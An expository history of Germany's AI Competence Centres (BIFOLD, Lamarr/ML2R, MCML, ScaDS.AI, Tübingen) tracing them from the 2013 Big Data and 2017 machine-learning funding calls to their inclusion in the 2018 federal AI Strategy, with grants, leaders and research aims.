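# Origins of Germany's AI Competence Centres in the 2018 National AI Strategy

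## The Big Data centres in Berlin and Dresden/Leipzig, from 2013

Germany's AI Competence Centres are five university-based AI research institutes: BIFOLD in Berlin, the Lamarr Institute in Dortmund, Bonn and Sankt Augustin, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, ScaDS.AI in Dresden and Leipzig, and the Tübingen AI Center. The federal and state governments fund them jointly, with no end date. They form a network with a sixth member, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a public-private partnership founded in 1988.

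The five university institutes grew out of six earlier centres, which were fixed-term projects. DLR Projektträger, which manages research projects for the federal research ministry, traces all six to two funding calls. The call of 20 February 2013 led to the Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC) and ScaDS Dresden/Leipzig. The call of 17 May 2017 led to four centres for machine learning, in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen and the Rhine-Ruhr region. The number fell to five when the two Berlin centres merged into BIFOLD, the only one of today's centres with two predecessors, according to idw's *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*. When the federal government adopted its Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Strategy) in November 2018, the two Big Data centres had been operating for four years.

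### How the federal government pays for university research

The Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF, since 2025 the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space) is the main federal funder of research, but Germany's sixteen states, the Länder, are responsible for universities and pay for their professors, buildings and running costs. Article 91b of the Basic Law, the German constitution, governs what the federal government and the states may fund together. In 2013, it allowed joint funding of university research buildings and individual research projects at universities, but not continuing support for a university institute. An amendment lifted that restriction in January 2015, a few months after both Big Data centres had opened.

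A federal ministry that wanted to build up a field at the universities in 2013 therefore relied on project funding, meaning a grant for a set number of years that ends unless the ministry renews it. Permanent funding, which the Max Planck Society receives from the federal government and the Länder, has no end date. A research centre on project funding can usually promise its staff jobs only until the grant runs out, and it has to argue for renewal every few years.

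Project funding starts with a funding call (*Bekanntmachung*), a notice in which the ministry sets out what it will fund, who may apply and on what terms. In a two-stage competition, applicants first submit a short outline. Reviewers assess the outlines, and the ministry then invites the best applicants to write a full proposal. Even a good proposal does not entitle an applicant to funding. In a September 2013 call for a different programme, the BMBF (2013) stated that applicants have no legal claim to a grant. A project management agency (*Projektträger*) handles much of the administration, including advising applicants, organising the reviews and checking how grant holders spend the money. DLR Projektträger, part of the German Aerospace Center, is one of the largest of these agencies.

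### The call of February 2013

The call's full title refers to competence centres for the "intelligent handling" of large volumes of data. A competence centre (*Kompetenzzentrum*) here is a research group or consortium funded to build up expertise in one field. Looking back, DLR Projektträger explains that the programme was created because digital sensors and control systems in everyday objects, together with the internet and social networks, had made data easy to produce and transmit, while the means of processing it were reaching their limits. The ministry expected benefits well beyond the computer industry.

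In June 2013, Günter Quast, a particle physicist in Karlsruhe, quoted the ministry's main terms for the centres to colleagues who were wondering whether to apply (Quast 2013, *Big Data Ideen / Perspektiven für HEP*). Outstanding universities and non-university research institutions could become centres. They had to focus, in subject and organisation, on the most important problems in acquiring, handling and exploiting large amounts of data. They also had to develop long-term strategies and carry out research projects. The ministry would fund "up to two" centres. Neither artificial intelligence nor machine learning appears in the passages Quast quoted.

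A parallel call offered funding for individual research projects, either between companies and researchers or between computer scientists and another scientific discipline with large amounts of data. Quast advised the particle physicists to apply to this call. He noted that big institutions were already preparing bids for the centres, among them the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), the particle accelerator laboratory DESY and the computing centres in Garching and Jülich, and he thought a general bid from particle physics had little chance.

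None of the institutions on Quast's list led a winning bid. On 10 March 2014 Johanna Wanka, who had become research minister in the same month as the call, announced at the CeBIT computer fair in Hanover that the two centres would go to Berlin and to Dresden/Leipzig. Both concepts had prevailed in a nationwide competition, according to TU Dresden's *Nationale Kompetenzzentren für Big Data auf der CeBIT angekündigt* (2014), but the winners did not yet have their grants. They still had to turn their concepts into detailed applications, with October as the planned opening date. (KIT came to lead a centre of a different kind, the Smart Data Innovation Lab, which industry and researchers set up together at about the same time.)

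The ministry's funding was modest. *Gathering expertise to fight data overload* (2014), an article from August 2014, puts it at roughly €10 million for the two centres together and a further €20 million for the research projects, so the centres received about a third of the Big Data money. TU Dresden's *Startschuss für das Big-Data-Kompetenzzentrum „ScaDS Dresden/Leipzig“* (2014) reports that ScaDS opened with a ceremony in Dresden on 13 October 2014 and received more than €5 million for a four-year build-up phase. That leaves about €5 million for BBDC, which began work in the same month and also had four years.

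### Berlin: one system for data management and machine learning

The Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) led BBDC. Its partners were the Zuse Institute Berlin, a centre for applied mathematics and computing; the Fritz Haber Institute of the Max Planck Society, which brought in materials research; the Beuth University of Applied Sciences; and DFKI. The day after Wanka's announcement, Soto (2014) reported in *BMBF sets up a big data center of excellence under the guidance* that the speaker was Volker Markl, head of TU Berlin's database group, and his deputy was Klaus-Robert Müller, head of its machine learning group.

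The choice of those two people follows from the centre's aim of merging their fields, data management and machine learning. Data management involves storing and querying data, often across many computers. Users only have to describe the result they want, and the database system determines how to compute it. Machine learning uses algorithms to find patterns in examples. *Infobrief Nr. 32* (2014), the newsletter of Gauß-Allianz, an association of German supercomputing centres, described the two as having existed side by side as separate fields until then. Stefan Edlich, one of BBDC's principal investigators, explained the practical problems this separation caused in an interview with McNulty (2015), *Behind the Scenes at the Berlin Big Data Center*. Analysts were using Hadoop, a software framework for spreading work over many machines, or the statistics language R, and their analyses often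 neither scaled to large data sets nor produced results in real time.

BBDC planned a single open-source system that would process a machine learning task much as a database processes a query. *Big Data-Zentren*, by Markl, Rahm and colleagues, says the system was to optimise the analysis automatically, split it up to run in parallel, adapt it to the available hardware and keep running when a component failed. It was also to cover statistics, linear algebra, computational linguistics and signal processing. If this worked, analysts would no longer also need to be experts in distributed computing. The Zuse Institute (ZIB) accordingly listed enabling more people to analyse data on this scale among the centre's aims.

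The partners' main test cases for such a system were materials research, medicine and online marketplaces for information. Edlich told McNulty that the data on one material's properties and its interactions with other materials normally come to about a terabyte. Finding out how materials behave together used to take many thousands of costly experiments. With a fast enough system and good learning algorithms, researchers could predict a material's properties and avoid much of the laboratory work. According to BHT's *Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC)*, Edlich's own part was to find new ways of debugging very large distributed systems.

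BBDC's best-known software, Apache Flink, grew out of an earlier data processing system called Stratosphere. Several Berlin universities and their partners had built Stratosphere with money from the German Research Foundation and others. Soon after BBDC opened, the system was renamed Flink and became a top-level project of the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after widely used open-source programs. BBDC used it as the base for its own work.

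Machine learning was thus part of BBDC from the start, not something the government added in 2018. Müller, who had a considerable reputation in the field, won Berlin's science prize in 2014. The announcement, idw's *Berliner Wissenschaftspreis des Regierenden Bürgermeisters für TU-Professor Klaus-Robert Müller*, credits him with helping to make support vector methods, a family of algorithms that learn from training examples, an industry standard and an important building block of Big Data analysis. The publications listed in Fraunhofer HHI's *Berlin Big Data Center (Phase 2)* are further evidence of machine learning's place in the centre. One, from 2017, is about recognising human actions in compressed video in a way that people can interpret. Another, which Markl and Müller co-wrote, is about using one set of hash codes (short digital fingerprints of data items) for several purposes. However,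 BBDC mainly set out to build a data-processing system, for which learning algorithms would be the most demanding work, so it would be an exaggeration to call it an AI centre under another name.

### Dresden and Leipzig: a service for other scientists

ScaDS stands for Competence Center for Scalable Data Services and Solutions, and providing services was part of its purpose. Its leaders were Wolfgang E. Nagel, director of the computing centre at TU Dresden, and Erhard Rahm, professor of databases at Leipzig University. TU Dresden's newsletter *ZIH-Info Nr. 82, April 2014* lists Nagel as coordinator and Rahm as deputy, but by the opening that October the university was presenting them as joint coordinators. The Max Planck Institute of Molecular Cell Biology and Genetics and the Leibniz Institute of Ecological Urban and Regional Development, both in Dresden, received funding as application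 partners. The centre also had about 20 associated partners from research and business.

The research programme dealt with data integration (combining incompatible data from many sources), the extraction of knowledge from data, and visual analysis. Rahm and Nagel, in *ScaDS Dresden/Leipzig*, described the working method as service-oriented. They planned to group applications by the kind of processing required, then develop services for each group that other disciplines and industries could also use. While the Berlin centre aimed to build one general system and test it on a few applications, the Saxon centre started with applications from five areas: life sciences, materials and engineering, environment and traffic, digital humanities, and business.

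Users could get help through a service centre with offices in Dresden and Leipzig. According to *ScaDS Dresden/Leipzig* (Jäkel, Peukert and colleagues, 2018), the staff assessed users' problems, helped put solutions into operation, provided access to analysis software and computing clusters, and ran training courses. In one case, environmental scientists wanted to use historical maps to study how settlements had spread over time, which required marking the built-up areas on each map. They worked with specialists in computer vision and high-performance computing to set up a procedure in which a learning algorithm divided the scanned maps into settlement and open land. It processed 5,700 maps, 800 gigabytes of images, in three hours, a job that would have taken days on ordinary workstations.

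The map project shows that Saxony, too, was using machine learning well before 2018. In another case, researchers combined decision forests with deep neural networks to identify structures in microscope images of developing zebrafish, and their paper won a prize at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2016. Rahm, Nagel and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data Competence Center ScaDS Dresden/Leipzig*, also report work with companies, including early warnings of faults in wind farms and a method for estimating how much longer an operation will last. They count more than 150 publications and over a dozen prototypes and services from the first four years. These are the leaders' own figures and measure activity more than benefit to users, but the output is respectable for a grant of a little over €5 million.

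The two centres also used each other's work. GRADOOP, the Saxon centre's system for analysing very large networks such as social networks or protein interactions, runs on Apache Flink. Its developers also contributed some of their methods to Flink's library.

### The second funding phase, from October 2018

In 2014 the ministry committed itself for only four years, and at the opening the Saxon partners were already presenting the service centre as a way to keep ScaDS running for longer. According to TU Dresden's *ScaDS Dresden/Leipzig* (2018), ScaDS passed an evaluation of its research in September 2017, and the partners then planned three more years. The second phase began in October 2018 and was to run until September 2021. Two Helmholtz centres joined as funded partners, one for environmental research in Leipzig and one in Dresden-Rossendorf. TU Dresden was meanwhile introducing a new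 computing system that it had designed for data-intensive work and machine learning. The centre's own history, *Big Data Competence Center (2014-2018)*, gives "further expansion and long-term continuation" as the goal of the extension, although the new grant also had an end date.

BBDC's second phase covered the same three years, and the centre received €7.5 million for it, according to DFKI's *Kick-off for BBDC II*. That is €2.5 million a year, about twice the annual rate of the first phase if BBDC's share then was near €5 million. The Technische Universität Braunschweig joined with a researcher who applied machine learning to data security, and the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, joined with one who was using large data sets to improve cancer diagnosis.

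The new phase at both centres thus started a month before the federal cabinet adopted the Strategy on 15 November 2018. The evaluation that led to the Saxon centre's new phase was more than a year old by then. At the kick-off meeting in Berlin, Markl and Müller presented plans for close cooperation with the new Berlin Center for Machine Learning, which was created through the ministry's second call.

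## The 2017 call and the four machine learning centres

The ministry published its second call on 17 May 2017, while the two Big Data centres were in their third year. The call's title translates as "Competence centres for the automated analysis of data by means of machine learning". The subject was still data analysis, and the title does not mention artificial intelligence.

### Why the ministry turned to machine learning

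According to DLR Projektträger, voice control, automatic translation and self-driving cars had shown the economic potential of machine learning, but more complex applications were reaching the limits of existing research. The ministry therefore worked with experts from research and business to identify the unsolved research problems.

One of these problems concerned autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, which use machine learning to recognise their surroundings. Because no programmer wrote the rules such a car follows, it can be hard to establish after an accident why it acted as it did. The ministry's experts concluded that a second, deterministic control system, one that always gives the same result for the same input, had to supervise the learning one. People also had to be able to reconstruct the second system's decisions in a dispute over liability.

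Many practical fields also had too little data of acceptable quality, and some everyday environments changed so fast that nobody could collect even the minimum number of examples. Researchers needed better ways to judge the quality of their training data. In 2013, by contrast, the ministry's main concern had been that there was more data than anyone could process.

The ministry planned to fund work on explaining a system's results, making learning methods robust (able to cope with unexpected conditions) and estimating how likely a given prediction is to be wrong. It also wanted methods that are deterministic, use computing power efficiently and can apply what they learn in one task to another. The reasons were largely economic. DLR Projektträger named the car industry, logistics, finance and medicine as the sectors with most at stake, and expected small and medium-sized companies to benefit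 especially.

The ministry also paid the Fraunhofer Society, a large organisation for applied research, to study the field. For the resulting study, *Maschinelles Lernen*, Döbel, Leis and colleagues (2018) analysed publications, patents and research projects, interviewed 18 specialists and held a workshop with 16 experts from science, business and politics. They considered several research questions especially relevant: how to learn from very large or very small amounts of data, how to combine machine learning with physical or expert knowledge, and how to make the resulting models safe and transparent. In a short version of the study, Fraunhofer (2018) grouped explainability, fairness and safety as one of three areas for new research.

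The study closely matches the ministry's list, but it cannot have been the basis for the call because it is dated 29 March 2018, ten months after the call and almost six months after the application deadline. It was also not an outside opinion, because one of the three Fraunhofer units that carried it out, the Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), became a partner in one of the winning centres.

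DLR Projektträger credits 20 years of ministry funding with helping to make Germany one of the leading scientific nations in machine learning. Döbel and colleagues found that Germany published more on the subject than any other European country except Britain, but that the United States, China and South Korea accounted for 73% of the patents they counted for 2006 to 2016. They recommended that public funding calls require more practical relevance, and the specialists they consulted wanted much more training in machine learning, including in the subjects that apply it.

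### The terms of the call

Thurow (2017) summarised the terms in *Förderinfo vom 14.06.2017*, a funding newsletter for researchers in Saxony-Anhalt. Universities could apply alone or together with non-university research institutes. Companies could not apply for a centre, but the ministry had a parallel call for joint research projects between science and business, with a deadline two weeks later. The ministry had split the Big Data money in much the same way in 2013.

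Applicants had to prove that they were outstanding in machine learning, and they needed a suitable existing regional core with powerful infrastructure. The second condition meant that the ministry was offering to enlarge existing clusters rather than build up machine learning where it was weak. Working with users or suppliers in at least one relevant industry, even if only regionally, was an advantage but not required. Outlines were due on 1 October 2017, four and a half months after the call appeared.

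The first phase of funding lasted four years. After three years, the ministry would have the centre evaluated and use the results to decide whether to extend the funding by three years. A centre that started in autumn 2018 therefore had funding until autumn 2022. It would be evaluated around autumn 2021 and, if that went well, might be funded until autumn 2025. The Big Data centres were on the same timetable.

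Permanent funding replaced the project grants on 1 July 2022, according to idw, so the possible end in 2025 no longer applied. The first of the four grants had been due to run out a month later.

Applicants to the same call could also bid for a "Future Innovation Lab", where mainly doctoral students and postdocs would develop their own ideas without much hierarchy. They would work on a research topic in groups of three to five, with help from master's students. Funding for the lab was limited to four years, and Thurow mentions no second phase. The ministry probably never funded a lab, since DLR Projektträger traces four centres but no lab to the call, and the winners' announcements in October 2018 also refer only to four centres.

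### The winners and their grants

The four winning centres were in Berlin, Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia. Döbel and colleagues found that the last three Länder had the highest density of both publications and patents in machine learning. Berlin had more than 50 AI start-ups, second in Europe after London. Because the ministry required an existing regional core, it was likely to choose centres in these places.

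TU Berlin (2018) announced about €8.5 million over four years for the Berlin Center for Machine Learning (BZML), with funding backdated to 1 August 2018. The Tübingen AI Center was to receive about €6.6 million over four years, starting 1 October, according to the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen to host one of four new Competence Centers for Machine Learning* (2018).

The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which the Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) and the Technical University of Munich (TUM) set up together, received €7.5 million over four years. LMU's *New AI project gets underway* (2019) makes clear that this sum was for MCML alone. TUM's *Munich Center for Machine Learning launched* gives the figure directly after a list of the four centres, so readers could easily mistake it for their combined total. That is impossible, because the Berlin and Tübingen grants already add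 up to €15.1 million.

The size of the first grant for the fourth centre, the Competence Center Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr (ML2R), is less clear. Fraunhofer IAIS's launch announcement, *Spreading Machine Learning*, gives a four-year term but no amount. The €8 million in ML2R's *Bericht 08/2020* is an additional grant that the ministry approved in December 2019. If ML2R's first grant was in the same range as the others, the ministry committed roughly €30 million to the four centres.

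| Centre | Institutions | Leaders | Start | First grant, over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZML | TU Berlin with the Freie Universität, the Humboldt-Universität, the University of Potsdam, the Charité and others | Klaus-Robert Müller, Volker Markl | 1 August 2018 | about €8.5 million |
| MCML | LMU, TUM | Thomas Seidl, Daniel Cremers, Bernd Bischl | announced in January 2019 | €7.5 million |
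| ML2R | TU Dortmund, University of Bonn, two Fraunhofer institutes | Katharina Morik, Stefan Wrobel | launch announced on 8 October 2018 | no sum in the announcement |
| Tübingen AI Center | University of Tübingen, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems | Matthias Bethge | 1 October 2018 | about €6.6 million |

The three known grants were a third to two thirds larger than the roughly €5 million that each Big Data centre had received for its first four years. They were still modest for groups of this size. MCML had 15 research teams, so its grant came to about €125,000 per team per year.

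### Berlin and Munich: theory, methods and applications

Müller and Markl, who already led BBDC, swapped roles at BZML, where Müller became speaker and Markl co-speaker. The new centre's first priority was machine learning theory and algorithms. Its researchers also wanted to find new applications and contribute to research in biomedicine, communication and the digital humanities, which use computers to study subjects such as history and literature.

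Müller explained that these fields have very similar needs despite their different subjects. Researchers in all of them have huge amounts of data from different sources and in different forms, and they want to combine these data in a meaningful and understandable way. The centre's fourth priority was therefore to make learning methods understandable. TU Berlin presented this as a condition for moving the methods from basic research into use in industry and science.

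MCML brought together computer scientists and statisticians. Its researchers planned to develop methods for particular types of data, such as networks, sensor readings and time series, which are sequences of measurements over time. TUM gave weather data, share prices, voice recordings and video as examples of time series. Better methods for video would help computers interpret what a camera sees, as self-driving cars must. The centre intended to test its work in industrial production, mobility, healthcare and the biosciences.

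Bischl, one of MCML's three coordinators, named automated modelling, open-source software and explainability as the keys to getting machine learning into everyday use. Automated modelling uses software to do part of the work of choosing and adjusting a model, which otherwise requires a specialist. Bischl also thought Germany had to train its citizens properly in statistics, data analysis and the use of algorithms. LMU announced a teaching programme for company employees, as well as practical problems for students.

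### Rhine-Ruhr: decisions that people can check

Dortmund easily met the requirement for an existing regional core. TU Dortmund points out that Thorsten Joachims, one of Morik's doctoral students there, wrote the first efficient implementation of the support vector machine. The software company RapidMiner began as a spin-off from the university. Dortmund had also been running a large research programme on machine learning with limited computing resources for nearly eight years. The other partners were the University of Bonn, Fraunhofer IAIS in nearby Sankt Augustin and the Fraunhofer Institute for Material Flow and Logistics in Dortmund.

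Of the three parts of ML2R's programme, the first, "human-oriented" machine learning, bears most directly on the safety of AI systems. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Maschinelles Lernen in die Fläche bringen* (2018), it aimed to let people understand, trace and validate decisions made with the help of AI. An explanation alone does not achieve this, because someone can follow a system's reasoning without knowing how often it goes wrong.

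ML2R therefore also worked on mathematical proofs. Its researchers tried to establish limits for the correctness, fairness, robustness and resource use of learning algorithms. A proof about a method in the abstract does not automatically hold for a program that runs the method on a particular chip, so they had to study the implementation as well as the algorithm. They combined the proofs with benchmark tests and with explanations of what a model had learned. In one case, three of them used a neural network to pick out typical examples from a data set, which makes the data easier for people to understand. Their paper won one of the two best paper awards at the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks in 2019.

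The second part of the programme covered running machine learning on small devices such as smartphones and sensors. By August 2020 the centre had a demonstrator that recognised objects about 30 times a second using half a watt. In the third part, researchers tried to add existing knowledge to learning systems to make their results reliable even when data were scarce or uncertain. For example, demonstrators for reading receipts and analysing court judgments used rules from human experts, gave each rule a weight and achieved good results with smaller training sets. This work addressed the shortage of good data that the ministry had identified before the call.

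Companies could send staff to work with the centre's researchers on a specific problem, and ML2R planned to offer them an open-source platform with data and models. By its own count, it had held 42 conversations with companies by August 2020, which shows interest but not that any working applications resulted. The warehouse equipment maker KION endowed a professorship at TU Dortmund. ML2R had aimed to become permanent from the start, and it described the post as a contribution to its basic funding once it did.

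### Tübingen: systems that cope with the unexpected

The Tübingen AI Center focused mainly on robustness. Bethge, a professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning, explained that people can still draw the right conclusions when conditions change, but even highly developed machines often fail in new situations. He gave the example of software meant to stop users from uploading violent images to social media. Slight changes to the pixels can make it classify such an image as safe. The centre's researchers looked for new principles that would let learning systems react predictably and transparently to outside interference and unexpected events.

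This research matters for safety because a system that performs well in tests can still fail in use, by accident or because someone has manipulated its input. The University of Tübingen also announced that the centre would investigate possible misuse of AI and that one junior research group would work on protecting sensitive data. Part of the work was organised as competitions in which research groups tried to find the best solution to a precisely defined problem.

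The Tübingen centre's regional base was Cyber Valley, an alliance of universities, research institutes and companies around Stuttgart and Tübingen. The university planned to create at least five professorships and many junior research groups within Cyber Valley, so the federal grant was one part of a much larger expansion.

The programmes in Berlin, Munich and the Rhine-Ruhr region all included explainability, but largely to get machine learning into use. Companies would not install a system they could not understand, and the ministry worried about liability. Only Tübingen announced research on what people might deliberately do with AI. Still, much of the technical work is the same whatever the motive, because a method for checking a model's decisions is as useful to a safety inspector as to a company deciding whether to buy the model.

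### The announcements of October 2018

Three of the centres were announced between 8 and 10 October 2018, after the federal cabinet had adopted an outline of its AI Strategy in July and five weeks before the Strategy itself. TU Berlin announced a centre for machine learning and did not use the term artificial intelligence. Fraunhofer IAIS presented ML2R as a step towards bringing German AI development to "a globally leading level", but did not mention a government strategy. It quoted the research minister, Anja Karliczek, who called ML2R one of four "central hubs" in Germany.

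Announcements in Tübingen explicitly linked the centres to the government's AI strategy. The university's English version said they would have "a key role" in it. The German version, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Tübingen erhält Kompetenzzentrum für Maschinelles Lernen* (2018), was slightly more cautious, saying they would have an important role in the strategy that the government had "announced". The German wording is more accurate, since the cabinet had not yet adopted the Strategy. The applicants had submitted their outlines a year earlier, in response to a call about data analysis.

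In September 2018, before the new centres had announced their grants, Karliczek asked Morik to coordinate Germany's competence centres for artificial intelligence, according to ML2R.

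## How the centres entered the Strategy and "AI made in Germany"

Germany had no national AI strategy when a new federal government took office in March 2018. Eight months later it had one, and the centres the research ministry had set up for data analysis had become the basis of a planned national AI network.

### The coalition agreement and the first plans

The governing parties, the CDU, CSU and SPD, planned in their coalition agreement, the Bundesregierung's *Koalitionsvertrag* (2018), to build a national research consortium for artificial intelligence and machine learning to make Germany a world leader in the field. The consortium was to grow out of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a forum of about 150 experts from science, business and associations that the research ministry had founded in 2017. The parties also agreed to set up an AI centre with France and to draw up a national "master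 plan" for AI.

The agreement's chapters on research and digital policy contain nothing about the Big Data centres or the competition for machine learning centres, whose application deadline had passed five months earlier. In a sentence about universities, however, the parties promised to examine how the federal government could use the amended Article 91b of the Basic Law to help fund selected excellent institutes without taking them out of their universities. They did not mention AI there, but the arrangement is close to the one the centres have today.

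Members of the Green parliamentary group found the AI plans vague and put 37 questions to the government. *Konkrete Ziele und Vorhaben der Bundesregierung im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018), the government's reply of 25 April, lists the machine learning centres as a current programme worth about €30 million. The three known grants total €22.6 million, which leaves roughly €7 million for the Rhine-Ruhr centre. The government also announced that the economics and research ministries would finish the master plan by autumn.

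### From the Chancellery hearing to the Key Points Paper

On 29 May 2018 Chancellor Angela Merkel invited experts from universities, research institutes and companies to discuss AI at the Chancellery. Research minister Karliczek also attended, according to the automation company Beckhoff, whose managing director was a guest. *At the Chancellor's national summit on artificial intelligence*, written by another guest, says the discussion was off the record, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone mentioned the centres.

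The cabinet adopted the Key Points Paper (*Eckpunkte*), its outline of the Strategy, on 18 July. The paper names the May hearing, the recommendations of an expert forum on autonomous systems and the ministries' own preparatory work among its foundations (Bundesregierung, 2018). The federal government planned to expand AI research considerably by funding "further" competence centres for machine learning, which would work with the existing federal and state centres for AI and Big Data as part of the national research consortium. The government's guiding principle was that diversity in research is a precondition for later diversity in the market.

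In the July paper, the government also said it wanted centres to offer internationally competitive pay and working conditions, and that it wanted to let the Big Data and machine learning centres create their own spin-off companies. It promised to start at once on linking German centres with French ones and on setting up new centres for particular subjects. However, it set no target number of centres and did not offer long-term funding. Each ministry had to pay for its measures out of its existing budget.

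In the same month, the CDU/CSU (2018) parliamentary group backed the consortium but wanted it to be an organisation with clear structures that would assign responsibilities in AI research. The group also wanted to preserve Germany's decentralised research system by strengthening research at existing sites.

### Consultation and adoption

Experts discussed the research plans at a forum in Berlin on 13 September. According to the government website de.digital, this was one of six specialist forums, and the government also received 109 comments in an online consultation of national associations, institutions and companies. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) reports that the vast majority of feedback on research supported a broad, decentralised approach. Participants agreed that Germany needed both basic research and work for particular industries, and they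 called for more research into assessing algorithms and making them understandable.

The government wrote this summary of reactions to its own plan. Many organisations with their own research sites would also have had good reason to welcome a plan that spread the money widely. Still, nothing suggests that the government pushed through a decentralised network against strong opposition.

The cabinet adopted the Strategy on 15 November, and the government planned to present it in detail at a digital summit in Nuremberg in early December. The labour ministry had by then joined the economics and research ministries as an author. Karliczek promised AI centres "that are visible internationally".

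The plans for the centres had grown since July, and the government now wanted twelve centres and at least 100 additional AI professorships. It also planned to agree soon with the Länder on long-term funding, so that the centres and their staff could plan ahead. For groups that had four-year grants and the prospect of three more years, this was the most important promise in the document. In return for the funding, the centres' work had to benefit society and be excellent by international standards. An advisory council with international members would evaluate them.

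### Existing centres, new centres and the target of twelve

The Strategy's official English version calls competence centres "Centres of Excellence". The government promised to develop the existing ones, establish more, and combine them into "a national network of at least twelve centres and application hubs". It did not name any of the six centres or say how many it counted as existing, so the target does not specify how many new centres Germany would get.

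The "further" centres the government meant in July were probably the four machine learning centres. None of their grants had started by then, and the government contrasted the new machine learning centres with existing ones for AI and Big Data. It may instead have meant centres beyond these four, since it had already listed their programme as current in April. By November this had changed, because all but the Munich centre had been made public.

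All six are therefore best counted as existing in November, which left at least six more centres or hubs to establish. If the government still regarded the four as additional, it had already funded a third of the target number before announcing the target.

The phrase "application hubs" makes the target even looser. The government wanted to attach "transfer hubs", which would help companies use research results, to both existing and future centres. If each hub counted separately, the government could reach twelve without founding another research centre. It also planned Centres of Excellence for labour research and two more to test autonomous systems in dangerous surroundings, but did not say whether any of these counted towards the twelve.

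DFKI was the only institute the government singled out in its plans for the network. The government described it as the world's largest research institute for AI, credited it with more than 70 spin-off companies and many patents, and promised to start talks with its shareholders immediately about the future of the public-private partnership. DFKI was an obvious choice because it already worked closely with industry and had a framework contract with the research ministry worth about €30 million for 2018 to 2022. That contract was worth about as much as the grants for all four machine learning centres combined, although it ran for a year longer.

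The national research consortium also changed between March and November. The coalition parties had wanted to build it out of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, but the Strategy made the platform an adviser and the centres members of the consortium. Other members would include outstanding university groups, computing facilities and the transfer hubs. The government described the consortium as a network between sites. The CDU/CSU group had wanted much more than that, an organisation with the power to assign responsibilities.

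### The case for spreading the centres across the country

The government argued for a network mainly because Germany's AI researchers, and the companies and other users who apply their work, were spread across the country. It said a single central cluster for all industries would not fit the structures that had evolved in Germany and could not meet the different needs of science, society and business. Some centres should therefore develop new methods, while others should solve problems in particular industries and work closely with companies.

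This is a good argument against a single centre, but it does not show that twelve are better than, say, four or five large ones. AI research was also less evenly spread than the government implied. Three Länder stood out in the figures from Döbel and colleagues, and the ministry itself had favoured established clusters in its 2017 call.

The government also argued that nobody could reliably predict which methods would succeed in such a fast-changing field. It would therefore build a broad, dynamic "ecosystem" for AI instead of backing individual approaches or applications. Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues' *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), published in May by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, gives the same reasoning in almost the same words. It thanks Matthias Bethge, who soon afterwards became head of the Tübingen centre, among others,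 for his help. Uncertainty about methods is a reason to fund several of them, but they could all be pursued at one large site, so the argument does little to support many locations.

Harhoff and colleagues nevertheless thought that German politicians and many research institutes had recognised important trends too late, and that machine learning was developing more slowly in Germany than elsewhere. They wanted the government to spend more, react faster, award money competitively and set measurable benchmarks for its progress. They also wanted particularly promising approaches to get enough support to be pursued intensively.

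They estimated federal funding for AI research at about €27 million a year for 2018 to 2021, enough to employ some 335 researchers. They called this estimate conservative because it covered the machine learning programmes and DFKI but left out broader technology programmes that included some AI. They suspected that Britain and France were spending more but had no comparable figures.

The German centres had small budgets compared with other AI institutes funded or proposed at the time. The Vector Institute in Toronto had received the equivalent of about €131 million from public and private sources. ELLIS, an initiative that leading European AI researchers had launched in April 2018, proposed a network of institutes with €100 million each in initial funding. Each institute's annual budget would rise to as much as €30 million, the same amount the ministry was giving all four machine learning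 centres together over four years.

ELLIS was also a plan for several sites, so a country can spread its research and still have large institutes if it is willing to pay for them. But the government did not set a minimum size for a centre, and without much more money, a target of twelve could produce many small centres that struggle to compete for the best researchers. The government acknowledged that companies often paid much better than publicly funded institutes, and it promised better pay, career prospects and research conditions.

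Harhoff and colleagues recommended regional ecosystems with national and international links, rather than moving AI research to one place. The CDU/CSU group explicitly supported the decentralised system. The disagreement in 2018 was more about money and speed than about location.

### What "AI made in Germany" meant

The government used the label "AI made in Germany" in two senses, both of which were already in the Key Points Paper. The first was a quality mark (*Gütesiegel*) that it wanted to be recognised worldwide. The second was a distinctive way of using the technology to benefit the country and society. A product could deserve the label in only one sense. For example, a very accurate system for manipulating customers might be excellent engineering without serving the public good.

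A *Gütesiegel* is normally a mark that an organisation awards to products that meet fixed criteria. The coalition parties had planned a real one for IT security. They wanted to work with industry to develop security standards for internet-connected products, and the mark would show consumers which products met the standards and how long those products would receive security updates.

There was no such scheme for AI. The Strategy contains no criteria for the label, no test and no body to award it. The government promised to examine how companies' AI systems could be audited, and whether public agencies or private institutions should check algorithmic decisions. It also promised to work with the German Institute for Standardization (DIN) on a plan for AI standards. These measures might have led to certification, but in 2018 no company or research centre could apply for the label.

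In practice, the label "AI made in Germany" resembled advertising. The German Federal Government's *AI – a brand for Germany* described it as an international brand for modern, secure applications that serve the common good and reflect European values. The government also promoted "AI made in Europe", with ethics built in at every stage of development and use, so it is hard to say what was specifically German about the approach.

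The centres came under the label "AI made in Germany" because the government listed the network of twelve first among the measures in a summary with that heading. The government did not require the centres to do anything specific to qualify for the label.

### "Weak" AI and research on explainability

The government limited the Strategy to "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science and can improve themselves in the process. "Strong" AI, by contrast, would match or exceed human intellectual abilities. The government divided its subject into five fields:

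- systems that draw logical conclusions or prove that hardware and software work correctly
- systems that model the knowledge of human experts
- pattern analysis and recognition, including machine learning
- robotics
- interaction between people and machines through language, images and gestures

The government had used almost the same list in its April reply to the Greens. Machine learning, the subject of four of the six centres, is only part of one field on the list, and data management, a main subject of the two Big Data centres, is not on it. In April the government still distinguished Big Data, which was mainly about analysing and integrating very large data sets, from AI, which was modelled more closely on human abilities. In July it still referred to centres for "AI and Big Data", but by November it wrote only of "Centres of Excellence for AI". These almost certainly included the two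 Big Data centres, which would then have become AI centres without any change in their research.

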